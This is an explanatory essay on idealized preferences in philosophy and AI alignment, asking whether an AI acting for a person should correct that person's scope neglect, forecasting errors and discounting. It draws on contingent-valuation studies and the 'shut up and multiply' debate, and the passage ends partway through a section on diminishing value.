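# Should idealized preferences correct for scope neglect, affective forecasting errors and temporal discounting?

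## What are idealized preferences, and where do biases enter?

An idealized preference is what a person would want, for their actual situation, under specified better conditions, such as full information or more time to think. Philosophers and economists developed the idea to explain what is good for a person. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in line with human aims, adopted it because a system that acts on someone's behalf needs a description of what that person wants, and the preferences people show day to day often rest on mistakes.

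An idealization procedure is the list of changes that turns actual preferences into idealized ones. The list might include more facts, more time or fewer errors. Its contents determine how an AI would treat three well-studied patterns in human choice: people respond weakly to the number of lives or things at stake, mispredict their own future feelings, and give less weight to what comes later.

### Stated, revealed and idealized preferences

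An actual preference is what a person wants now. We can learn people's preferences by asking them, which gives their stated preferences, or by watching them choose, which gives their revealed preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the simplest rule for inferring preferences from choices: a person ranks X at least as high as Y if they have picked X from a set of options that included Y. People can state preferences about things they will never get to choose, such as the layout of Paradise, while an AI can observe choices for itself as events unfold. Gabriel (2020) grants this advantage of choices in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, but argues that choices alone make a poor target.

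The most obvious problem with inferring preferences from choices or statements is that both can rest on false beliefs. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and faces two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. His choice and his sincere statement "I want box A" both indicate a preference for box A, but giving it to him would not help him. Haste causes a similar problem, because a choice made in ten seconds looks the same in the data as one that took a month.

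Preferences can also be inconsistent. The Arbital entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a diner who picks onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. No ranking of the toppings fits all three choices, so an AI cannot infer the diner's preference from them. One remedy the entry suggests is to work out what the diner would ask for after learning that these choices are circular.

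Some choices only look inconsistent, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who declines the last apple in a bowl but would take it if the bowl also held an orange. She breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, under which adding an option she does not pick should make no difference. But she has a good reason, since she does not want to take the last piece of fruit, and an AI that corrected her choice to fit the rule would override her wish to be polite.

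Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them because of ignorance, addiction or steep discounting of the future, and that people with few opportunities often learn to want less. Emergencies are too rare to provide much evidence of what people prefer in them. Many different sets of aims would explain the same observed behaviour equally well, so even with a complete record of someone's choices, the AI has to assume something about how rational that person is.

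### Full-information theories

The usual remedy is to consider what people would want if they knew more. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces this family of theories to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, which says that, moral considerations aside, the better of two options for a person is the one they would prefer once fully acquainted with both. Information can create wants as well as remove them. For example, someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it but still benefit from eating it. Sobel thinks the purpose of idealizing is to make preferences respond to what an option would really be like. The philosopher David Enoch doubts that theories which ground a person's good in their desires can justify departing from the person's actual desires.

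In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a psychological version of the idea, a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person confronts a desire with the relevant facts, repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable moment. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt excluded every other influence therapists use, including their prestige, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and induced states such as relaxation. For Brandt, a desire is irrational if it would not survive this process, and rational otherwise.

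Brandt accepted the awkward result that some desires pass his test because they took hold so firmly in early life that no amount of information will shift them. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who knows the dangers, or an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing family and job, then has a rational desire. By the same reasoning, if a person remains indifferent to large numbers after learning every relevant fact, Brandt's test gives no ground for calling that bias a defect.

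Idealized preferences also depend on whose information is used. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, notes that Brandt distinguished objective rationality, which uses all available relevant information, from subjective rationality, which uses the beliefs that the agent's own evidence supports. When an AI knows much more than its user, the two standards can lead to different actions.

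The economist John Harsanyi similarly distinguished manifest preferences, which behaviour shows, from "true preferences". A person's true preferences are those they would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning possible and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Manifest preferences can go wrong through factual error, careless logic or strong emotion at the moment of choosing. Harsanyi therefore adds good reasoning and a calm mind to Brandt's requirement of good information.

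Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, classes Harsanyi's true preferences as ideal preferences, which would require complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. He contrasts them with informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and considered judgement. Both kinds must meet standards of information and consistency (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C), but the standards for informed preferences are lower and can vary with the choice. Fumagalli defends the informed version and thinks the usual criticisms do count against the ideal one.

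Peter Railton changed the question put to the idealized person. His essay "Moral Realism", first published in 1986 and included in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton 2003), starts with an actual individual, A, and imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of A's own body, psychology, circumstances and history. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. He does not ask what A+ wants for himself, because A may need things that a being who knows everything has no use for, such as a map or a second opinion.

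Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he cannot tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self and advisor, knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids and what will happen if he goes without them. He would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids. On Railton's account they are therefore good for Lonnie, and the facts about his body and situation that the advisor would draw on make them good. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) criticizes the account, but the advisor remains a natural model for an AI that has to help people as they are.

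### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky had a different purpose, which was to find a goal to give a superintelligent AI. He calls Fred's request for box A a decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along. Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wished to be. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity. Yudkowsky described it as a starting point, a way of asking people what they want done with such a system, and said he might scrap it.

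The condition "knew more" covers the boxes. Tell Fred where the diamond is and he will predictably ask for box B.

"Thought faster" covers people who have the facts but have not worked through them. Yudkowsky's example is someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but would see and prefer a much simpler method after another week of thought. He extends the phrase to include thinking better as well as longer.

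The condition "were more the people we wished we were" goes further, because it can remove a desire. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that the real cause is hatred, that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition because Fred's own standards rule it out.

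People also change by talking to each other, and the condition "had grown up farther together" accounts for this. The AI should model a person whose views develop among other people, since a person who decided everything alone would turn out differently.

The remaining conditions concern disagreement and the procedure itself. Where humanity's later decisions are unpredictable, the AI should leave options open. Where people's wishes conflict, it should weigh how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a firm wish held by 10 percent might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. Finally, the extrapolation should run as people wish. It should count only the desires a person would want it to count, and it may rewrite or replace its own method if people would want that. Whether it corrects one of Fred's biases therefore depends partly on whether Fred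 would want the correction.

Yudkowsky offered rough measures of how extrapolating a person's preferences can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability in the result. Muddle is self-contradiction, as with someone who would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they had none. Distance is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as they are today. At short distance they would readily agree, at medium distance they would need long education and argument first, and at long distance they would find the result incomprehensible. He thought people helping their friends should stay at short distance.

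### Beliefs, reasoning and concerns

These procedures can change a person's factual beliefs, reasoning and concerns. Factual beliefs include those about the world, such as where the diamond is, and those about oneself, such as how one will feel next year. Reasoning is how the person gets from beliefs to choices, which involves doing the arithmetic, keeping all the known facts in mind and drawing the conclusion that follows. Concerns are what the person cares about for its own sake, and how strongly.

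Better beliefs and reasoning need not improve what a person cares about. Gabriel draws this point from David Hume, who held that someone could be fully informed, reason flawlessly about means, and still pursue any goal, including self-harm. So a procedure that corrects only factual and logical errors might not change a person's indifference to distant strangers or to their own old age.

Learning facts can change what a person cares about, so "full information" can describe two different methods. Take a man who enjoys hunting and does not know what the deer goes through. One method is to calculate what he would choose if his mistaken beliefs were corrected but his enjoyment and his concern for animals kept their present strength. The other, as in Brandt's therapy, is to show him the facts vividly and repeatedly and see what he still wants. This exposure may end his enjoyment or increase his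 concern, so the two methods can give different answers about whether he would go hunting.

The instruction "remove biases" is loose in the same way. A bias is a departure from some standard, and an AI needs different evidence for each kind of standard. To correct a false belief, it needs evidence about the world. To correct reasoning, it needs a rule that the person accepts but has failed to follow. To change how strongly someone cares about something, it needs either evidence that the person wants to care more or less, or its own view of how much they ought to care. This difficulty arises in Arbital's list of directions of extrapolation, which includes greater self-knowledge and self-control. Arbital acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others.

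### Three patterns and three choices

Scope neglect, or scope insensitivity, is valuing a much larger amount of a good hardly more than a smaller one. For example, a person may offer nearly the same sum to protect a few birds as to protect many.

Affective forecasting is predicting how one will feel in a future situation. One common error is the impact bias, overestimating how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings.

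Temporal discounting is giving an outcome less weight the later it comes. Some of this discounting may reflect risk or changed circumstances. The rest is pure time preference, which is caring less about an outcome only because it comes later. Present bias is giving extra weight to the immediate present, which can make a person reverse a plan when the time comes to carry it out.

An invented person, Ana, shows how each pattern might look to an observer. She would give a charity at most $50 to save one life and at most $60 to save a hundred. She has been offered a job in another city and wants to take it because she expects to be much happier there for years. She also means to save a tenth of her salary for old age, but each payday she spends it and resolves to start next month.

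In each case, an AI that manages Ana's affairs could consider a correction, which is a change to the preference it has inferred for her, meant to remove the effect of a bias. The same behaviour could have several sources.

| Ana's choice | A mistaken belief | A slip in reasoning | A concern of her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 for one life, $60 for a hundred | She has no real grasp of what a hundred deaths would involve | She holds that every life counts equally, but her offer does not follow from it | She gives in order to do her part, and the number matters little to her |
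| Taking the job | She expects a happiness that will fade within months | She thinks about the new city and forgets the commute she already knows about | She wants the challenge, and would go even if it made her no happier |
| Spending instead of saving | She believes that next month she really will start | She never works out what small monthly sums would come to by retirement | She cares less about herself at seventy-five than about herself now |

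Ordinary experience will not correct these biases for Ana. Railton expects people's wants to move towards their interests by trial and error. In his example, Lonnie happens to drink some lemon-lime soda, feels better, and in time comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. But Railton warns that this learning becomes unreliable as the link between a want and its results grows less direct. Ana will probably reach old age, but only once, and she will never meet the people her donation did or did not save.

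What the AI should do depends on which column's explanation is correct. If Ana's offer to the charity results from a reasoning error, the AI could point out the mismatch and let her name a new figure. If the AI instead assumes that she must care a hundred times as much about a hundred lives as about one and scales up her $50 to match, it will infer that she wants to give $5,000.

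## How little do people's valuations respond to numbers?

Ana offered the charity $50 to save one life and $60 to save a hundred. Similarly, in a well-known 1992 experiment, people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as others offered to save 200,000. Later surveys have often found a stronger response to numbers, but offers still tend to grow much more slowly than the numbers do. Economists gathered most of this evidence while arguing over how to price environmental damage. Researchers can measure how weak the response is without deciding whether it is a mistake.

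### The waterfowl study

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon expected the governments claiming damages to use contingent valuation, a survey method in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price. The company hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to investigate the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) tested whether people offer more for a larger amount of something they want, which is one of the method's most basic requirements.

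The team gave shoppers at two Atlanta malls a questionnaire about migratory waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. A new regulation would make the owners cover these ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass on the cost through higher prices. Each shopper read only one estimate of how many birds the nets would save, either about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 a year. After a reminder to think about income, expenses and other uses for the money, each shopper wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year.

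The researchers collected 1,205 questionnaires and excluded 350 of them from the main analysis. Of these, 206 had no numerical answer, and 95 had a zero that the researchers classed as a protest against the question. The team also removed 31 statistical outliers and 18 implausibly large offers, most of them above a quarter of the person's income. The other 855 answers gave these results:

| Birds saved each year | People | Mean offer | Median offer | Standard deviation |
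|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | $187 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | $132 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | $166 |

The medians were identical, and the means differed little compared with the spread of answers within each group. Most of the team's statistical tests found no reliable difference. Losing 29 percent of the answers is a weakness, although the team reports that other ways of cleaning the data led to the same conclusions. The samples may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. The team estimates that the samples would have had to at least double in size before the differences in its better-fitting model became statistically significant. A larger sample might have shown that the extra $8 was real, but $8 would still be a small response to a hundredfold increase.

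Exxon stood to gain from evidence against the method. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, writes in the foreword to the second edition that Exxon put no pressure on the choice of topics. William Desvousges recalls that the team was responding to a request from Exxon that listed research ideas. He also says he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

### Scope elasticity

Scope elasticity is the percentage change in willingness to pay for a one percent change in the amount of the good. At an elasticity of 1, willingness to pay grows in proportion to the amount, and at 0 it does not change. In *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021) give the example of an elasticity of 0.4, at which a 10 percent improvement in the environment raises willingness to pay by 4 percent.

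Suppose one group offers W₁ for an amount Q₁, and another group offers W₂ for a larger amount Q₂. The elasticity is then:

ln(W₂ / W₁) ÷ ln(Q₂ / Q₁)

The largest waterfowl group had 100 times as many birds as the smallest, but its mean offer was 1.1 times as high. The elasticity is ln(88/80) ÷ ln(100), or 0.095 ÷ 4.605, which is about 0.02. At that rate, doubling the number of birds adds about 1.4 percent to the offer. Ana's elasticity is about 0.04.

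Some economists use a midpoint formula instead, which divides each change by the average of the two values. It gives about 0.05 for the waterfowl study. The two formulas can give very different results when the amounts are far apart, so elasticities from different studies are comparable only if the researchers calculated them the same way.

With an elasticity of 1, the households asked about 200,000 birds would have offered $8,000 a year each. Few could afford that, so proportional growth is an unrealistic standard for household payments. The economists Amiran and Hagen showed that ordinary consumer theory allows any elasticity between 0 and 1, however close to 0. Burrows and colleagues proposed 0.2 as the lowest believable value, at which the waterfowl offers would have risen from $80 to about $200. Dugstad and colleagues reject this cut-off because it has no clear basis in theory or evidence.

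### The dispute over contingent valuation

In 1984, before the waterfowl study, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman used survey results to argue that people would pay little more to clean up every lake in Ontario than to clean up the lakes in one small part of it. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, read the values off Kahneman's graph and found that the offers for the whole province were about 50 percent higher.

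The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge whether contingent valuation was reliable. The panel reported in 1993 that a well-run survey could provide a starting point for assessing damages in court, but it wanted evidence that separate groups gave adequately different answers when asked about different amounts of damage.

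Panel members later explained that "adequately" did not mean "by a statistically significant amount". Statistical significance depends on the number of respondents as well as the size of the difference, so even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough respondents. They would distrust a survey if its results were "implausibly unresponsive to the scope of the insult", which they accepted was a matter of judgement.

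Richard Carson, an economist who led the economic part of the government's damage assessment for the Exxon Valdez, became a leading defender of the method. His main objection to the waterfowl study is that the questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl. Someone who cared about the survival of the population, and not about each bird, could reasonably have seen all three losses as minor. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, thinks many professional ecologists would have answered as the shoppers did. He reports that Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a shopping mall with losses of 1 percent and 10 percent of the population, and found a sizeable and statistically significant difference.

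Carson's 1997 review lists over 30 studies in which separate groups gave significantly different answers for goods that differed in scope. Two of the strongest were large face-to-face surveys, one about deposits of the pesticide DDT off Los Angeles and the other about a conservation zone at Kakadu in Australia. In both, people offered almost twice as much for the larger good.

These results disprove the claim that such surveys can never detect a response to scope. But a list of successes does not show how often surveys fail, and a statistically significant difference can still be far from proportional. Carson also counted results that were significant only at the 10 percent level, and two entries on his list are reanalyses of Exxon-funded experiments that had originally shown no effect. He also trimmed extreme answers from the waterfowl data and found a significant link between the offers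 and the share of birds saved, but he accepted that the trimmed averages did not rise steadily. He wrote that the waterfowl study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity for anyone willing to rely on a quick survey in a shopping mall.

Later reviews give a more mixed picture. *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) cites a review by Burrows and colleagues of surveys about things that people value without using them. In 27 of 59 studies, people asked about a larger amount did not offer significantly more than a separate group asked about a smaller one.

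Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, reanalysed published surveys in which each person votes yes or no to a single price. They reran 52 comparisons between groups, nine of them about scope. Using one common estimate of average willingness to pay, they found no significant difference in five of the nine. Among the estimation methods they could apply to all 52 comparisons, the share of significant results ranged from 35 to 73 percent. A yes or no to one price reveals little about how much a person would pay, so these surveys can miss a real response to scope. Whitehead and colleagues warn against treating their results as a verdict on contingent valuation.

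### Oil spills in Norway

In a survey about the Lofoten Islands in Arctic Norway, people's valuations responded moderately to the size of an oil spill. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, analysed data from 1,400 Norwegians who had read about a future spill. Each person saw one of four sizes, with figures for the birds and seals it would kill, the length of coast it would soil (from 5 kilometres for the smallest spill to 400 for the largest), and the time before seafood would be safe again. They then voted for or against a yearly tax to prevent the spill.

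Estimated willingness to pay rose with each increase in spill size, from 1,086 kroner for the small spill to 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869 kroner for the very large one. Only the difference between the smallest and largest spills was statistically clear. Lopes and Kipperberg used the midpoint formula and report an elasticity of 0.27 between those two. The logarithmic formula gives about 0.12, six times the waterfowl figure but still far below 1.

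These estimates depended on choices in the analysis. Lopes and Kipperberg excluded about a quarter of respondents because of the reasons they gave for their votes, and counted 149 uncertain yes votes as no votes. When they used a method that assumes less about how willingness to pay varies across the population, the estimates moved closer together, to 1,141 and 1,327 kroner, and the elasticity fell to 0.08.

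### Seeing the sizes side by side

In all these comparisons, separate groups each value one amount. Sensitivity is much easier to find when the same people value several amounts. Carson reports that people in such tests almost always respond to the differences.

Someone who reads about a loss of 2,000 birds and sees no other figure has little to compare it with, and may not know whether it is large. Someone who reads only about a loss of 200,000 has the same difficulty and may choose the same sum of money. People who see both figures can tell that one is a hundred times the other, and only the number differs between the two options. In the foreword to the waterfowl study, Boyle points out that shoppers normally see the alternatives when they buy something. Tests with separate groups therefore demand more of people than everyday purchases do.

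Critics reply that people who see several amounts may be trying to look consistent. After offering $25 for a small improvement, they know they should offer more for a large one, whether or not they have thought about how much larger it is. Carson answers with a survey about raising the water level of Mono Lake in California. People valued the first two rises highly, but they put a much lower value on the third, which would have toppled many of the rock towers that make the lake famous. They were therefore not following a rule that more water is always worth more money.

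Sensitivity to scope also depends on when people learn the amounts. Lopes and Kipperberg describe an experiment by Bateman and colleagues in which some people learned at the start all the amounts they would value, while others learned them one at a time. Those who knew the full range from the start responded to scope even when the researchers compared answers across separate groups, but those who learned the amounts one at a time did not reliably do so.

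One recent side-by-side study produced higher elasticities than the Norwegian oil-spill survey. Chung showed 246 people in London, mostly students, a nine-minute tour of the Amazon rainforest, either in virtual reality or as an ordinary video. Everyone then valued two programmes, one protecting 20 percent of the forest and the other 50 percent. The average offer rose from £7.20 to £12.76 after virtual reality and from £6.27 to £10.49 after video. Chung reports elasticities of 0.588 and 0.576.

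Half of these participants made real donations, with a random draw deciding which of their two offers they paid. They gave far less than people who answered hypothetically, but they still responded to the size of the programme. After virtual reality, the average real donation rose from £2.33 to £4.03. The weak response in other surveys is therefore probably not an unavoidable feature of giving money, though Chung's design does not show what separate groups would have given.

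Dugstad and colleagues found elasticities between 0.13 and 0.58 in a Norwegian study of renewable energy, in which people chose between packages with different features and costs. They also warn that many researchers who use this kind of study assume each extra unit is worth the same as the last. That assumption fixes the elasticity at 1, so these studies cannot show whether people respond in proportion to quantity.

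### One victim and many

Research on helping people has led to the claim that they become less willing to help as the number of people in need grows, an effect called compassion fade. This is more extreme than scope neglect, which only requires offers to rise too slowly, not to fall.

In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked people to contribute towards expensive medical treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight, with the same total sum needed in both cases. Among people who saw identifying details such as names and photographs, those who read about the single child offered more. In related experiments by Kogut and Ritov, most people favoured the group when they could compare the two appeals and choose between them.

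The wider evidence on compassion fade is less settled. Butts and colleagues (2019), in *Helping One or Helping Many?*, combined 41 studies with 13,259 people and found that people intended to help less, and did help less, when there were more victims. But Majumder and colleagues did not find the advantage for a single identified child when they repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with a much larger sample. A combined estimate can be too high if researchers publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones, so this failed replication is a reason for caution about compassion fade. It does not undermine the evidence for scope neglect, which does not depend on help falling as numbers rise.

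### Why might numbers count for so little?

Lopes and Kipperberg collected thirteen explanations for weak responses to scope from the literature on environmental surveys. Some concern statistics, such as small samples and the treatment of unusual answers. Others concern what people value, how well they know the good, and how researchers describe it. The table compares four explanations that concern the respondents and adds a fifth based on how people process numbers. The five make different predictions about when offers should respond to scope.

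| Explanation | Prediction for separate groups | Prediction for side-by-side comparison | What should strengthen the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical image sets the feeling | Similar offers, because every group pictures much the same scene | A stronger response, because the number now stands out | Pictures that convey scale |
| People buy moral satisfaction | Similar offers, even for quite different good causes | Little change, unless giving more feels better | Leaving out people who pay for the satisfaction |
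| Extra units are worth less and less | Offers rise at first and then level off | The same levelling off | Testing smaller amounts |
| People misunderstand or doubt the description | Similar offers when the difference is unclear or hard to believe | A stronger response if the comparison makes the difference clear | A clearer and more believable description |
| People handle numbers imprecisely | Offers that are too high for small amounts and too low for large ones | A stronger response, because comparing is easier than judging one figure | Familiar units and a reference point |

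Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade proposed that people base their valuations on a typical image. Someone asked about dying waterfowl may picture a single bird covered in oil and choose a sum based on how that makes them feel. The number of birds has little effect on the sum, because the picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. This explanation fits the identical medians in the waterfowl study.

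Chung's experiment only partly tests the idea. People who used virtual reality felt much more present in the rainforest than people who watched the video, but they responded no more to scope. Both groups saw the protected areas at different scales, and no group received only text, so the experiment cannot show whether pictures work better than words. Among the virtual reality users, those who felt more present did respond more to the programme's size, but this finding was exploratory, and those users may have differed in other ways.

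The idea of moral satisfaction comes from Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), who argued that people pay for the good feeling of contributing to a cause. In their telephone survey, one group offered an average of $136 for a broad set of environmental services, another offered $152 for better disaster preparedness, and a third offered $123 for rescue equipment and personnel. Kahneman and Knetsch regarded each good as part of the one before it. When the first group divided up their $136, they assigned only $14 to rescue equipment and personnel.

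Carson objects that the people asked about environmental services had little reason to think of disaster preparedness. He also points out that offers range from $0.65 for a fishing plan in Florida to $5,000 for an arthritis treatment, so people are not paying one standard price for feeling good. Moral satisfaction could still affect how they respond to different amounts of the same good. In the Norwegian survey, adjusting for people whose reasons suggested this motive raised the elasticity from 0.27 to 0.38, but the statistical tests for scope did not improve.

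Economists usually explain a weak response to numbers by diminishing value. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a study by Kontoleon and Swanson in which people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of giant panda habitat, but almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200. So a weak response at large amounts can reflect what people really value. The waterfowl results are harder to explain this way. If the average offers reflected the worth of the birds, the first 2,000 were worth four cents each, and the other 198,000 were each worth about a thousandth of that. Few people would have a reason to value birds like this, unless they cared mainly about getting the ponds covered.

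If people handle numbers imprecisely, their offers would follow a similar curve without any change in what they value. Someone unsure how many birds 200,000 is, or what a fair contribution would be, may stay close to a sum that seems normal for a good cause, which would be too high for a small number of birds and too low for a large one. The wide spread of offers in the waterfowl study does not establish this, because people with different incomes and concerns would also give different answers. A better test would be to ask the same people twice and see whether those with the least stable answers also respond least to the number.

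Problems with the description have the most direct evidence. Carson cites a survey by Ready in which people valued saving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than saving 75 percent of them, probably because they did not believe that anyone could save them all. He also cites a survey by Krieger in which people valued a full programme to inform anglers about toxins in fish no differently from a partial one, until Krieger rewrote the questionnaire to make it easier to understand.

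In the Norwegian survey, Lopes and Kipperberg also measured whether people believed the scenario. They told respondents that the spill was certain to happen without new safety measures, but people on average gave the small spill a 54 percent chance and the very large one only 27 percent, which made preventing the large one seem less valuable. When Lopes and Kipperberg adjusted for these beliefs, estimated willingness to pay ranged from 1,020 kroner for the small spill to 2,394 kroner for the very large one, and the elasticity rose from 0.27 to 0.41. People would still pay only about 2.3 times as much to prevent a spill that would soil 80 times as much coast, so disbelief explains only part of the weak response.

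## Is insensitivity to numbers an error or a value?

People who offer little more to save a hundred lives than to save one may care about every life equally but fail to reflect this in their offers. Or they may care less about each additional life than about the first.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose Ana now gives $10 to save one life and $12 to save a hundred, the same ratio as before.

### The argument for multiplying

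Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* that a hundred lives are worth a hundred times as much as one, and that people should act on this even when it feels wrong, which he sums up as "shut up and multiply".

He starts from a preference that almost everyone shares, for saving more lives rather than fewer. He then claims that the value of saving someone does not depend on how many other people exist. If each life saved adds the same value, saving a hundred lives is worth a hundred times as much as saving one.

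The argument also assumes that when lives are at stake, the result matters more than how it comes about. Yudkowsky does not believe this about everything. He would rather music be composed by people than by a program with no feelings, because he cares about the joy of composing as well as the finished piece.

Finally, he has to explain why our feelings don't match the arithmetic. In Kogut and Ritov's experiment, people gave more for one sick child than for eight. He argues that people feel more emotion when they attend to a single child than when they spread their attention over eight. The larger gift therefore reflects how attention works and is not evidence that eight children are worth less than one.

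One of his examples shows how ignoring numbers can lead people to save fewer lives. Suppose you have $100. You can spend $20 apiece on five projects that each save 5,000 lives, or all of it on one project that saves 50,000. If 5,000 lives and 50,000 lives feel about equally important, five successes will look better than one, and you will save 25,000 people instead of 50,000.

The example is convincing, but it supports only part of the conclusion. Anyone who prefers 50,000 survivors to 25,000 should choose the single project, even if they think the second 25,000 people matter only slightly. To work out how much Ana should give, we also need to know how much better it is to save the larger number. The factor of a hundred comes entirely from the claim that each life adds the same value, which Ana's offers suggest she may not accept.

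*Shut Up and Multiply*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, recommends following the slogan in its title only when you can tell that your intuition is wrong and the calculation is right. When you can't tell, it advises doing the calculation and then following your intuition.

### The hundredth viewing of a film

The computer engineer Wei Dai questions the argument by comparing scope neglect with boredom. Someone who pays for a cinema ticket would not pay a hundred times as much to watch the same film a hundred times, because the later viewings are worth less to them. Nobody calls that an error, and Yudkowsky himself regards boredom as a part of human nature worth protecting. Dai asks why it should be a defect to value helping each additional stranger less.

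Dai also doubts that poor arithmetic is the cause. People can multiply by eight in other settings, and their response to strangers already weakens between one person and two. Dai thinks evolution probably shaped this response, as it shaped boredom. But evolution also gave people tendencies they would gladly lose, so we can't infer from the origin of Ana's response whether she would want to keep it.

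Saving two people does not feel twice as good as saving one, but Ana could accept this about her feelings and still decide in proportion to the number of people saved. Deciding about films in this way would be absurd, because we value watching a film only for the experience it gives us. Some people say they value strangers' lives apart from any good feeling, and Dai accepts that the comparison with films starts to fail there. Dai still finds the comparison useful as a test. A reason for valuing lives in proportion to their number should not apply equally well to films, which rules out "Saving people makes me feel good."

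The comparison is also weak because boredom builds up in a single viewer, whereas the hundredth stranger is a different person who loses as much by dying as the first. A closer parallel would be a hundred people each watching the film once, and the last viewer's enjoyment is worth as much as the first's. Only the rescuer's thrill fades over a hundred rescues, so the comparison with boredom supports Ana's offers only if she gives for her own satisfaction.

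Dai notes that some people regret their boredom, such as a music lover who no longer responds to a favourite piece, or a wife who wishes she were still as deeply in love with her husband. They might remove these changes if they could. But someone who removed some boredoms and kept others might end up repeating the one thing that never bored them. Someone who removed all scope neglect might sacrifice everything else they valued to help strangers who cared little about them. Dai suspects that, after reflection, people would choose to become more empathetic but would stop short of valuing lives in full proportion to their number.

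### Multiply or divide?

If Ana decides that her offers should be proportional to the number of lives, she still has to choose a price per life, and her two offers imply different prices.

| Rule | One life | A hundred lives |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's present offers | $10 | $12 |
| Multiply: keep her price for one life | $10 | $1,000 |
| Divide: keep her total for a hundred | 12 cents | $12 |

Both corrections are linear, so each life adds the same amount. A price of $1 a life is also linear, but it would lower her first offer and raise her second. Consistency alone therefore does not determine the direction of the correction. The choice can reverse her decision. If a charity could save a hundred people for $500, Ana would pay under the first correction and refuse under the second.

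In the 2010 essay "Shut Up and Divide?", Dai points out that people react strongly to one person's suffering and weakly to the suffering of millions, and that both reactions are equally human. Dai asks why we should derive our values from the first reaction and discard the second. In *Questioning the Foundations of EA*, Dai (2022) suggests that the essay also counters an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argues that if we would make sacrifices to save a child drowning nearby, we should make similar sacrifices for children far away. His argument influenced effective altruism (EA), a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Dai concludes only that we are confused and should be uncertain, and does not recommend dividing our weak concern for millions to decide how much to care about each person.

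Readers who replied to Dai looked for a reason to prefer multiplication. One suggested that human concern evolved in groups of at most a few hundred people, so we should trust our small-scale reactions and extend them. Dai answered that our ancestors also cared little about neighbouring groups, and raided them. The appeal to evolution does not explain why we should extend the compassion rather than the hostility.

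Another reader argued that knowing people well shows us most clearly what makes people worth caring about, and that we can reason that strangers have similar qualities. Dai doubts that care works like this, because care seems to depend mostly on relationships, such as kinship and past help. A father may care more about a child of his own whom he has never seen than about someone else's child.

The reply most relevant to idealized preferences concerns what people want to want. One reader admitted to often having no desire to help strangers, but wished to have that desire more and noticed no wish to care less. If Ana feels the same, she has a reason to raise her offer for the hundred. Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were" also covers this kind of wish.

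Nobody in the exchange knew how common such wishes are. Dai imagined offering a hundred random people a machine that could make them care much more about humanity in aggregate, care less about strangers, or stay as they are, and doubted that most would choose the first option. Another reader expected most people to stay as they are, because altering one's brain is frightening, and almost nobody to choose caring less. These are guesses, but they suggest that people may not find multiplying and dividing equally acceptable, even though both are arithmetically consistent.

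We also have some reason to trust Ana's $10 more than her $12, since her feeling about a hundred deaths may hardly reflect the number. This is not conclusive, because her reaction to a single victim may include a wish to feel helpful that has little to do with what the life is worth.

### Diminishing value

Ana might defend her offers by saying that each extra life matters a little less than the one before. Whether this defense works depends on which lives she counts.

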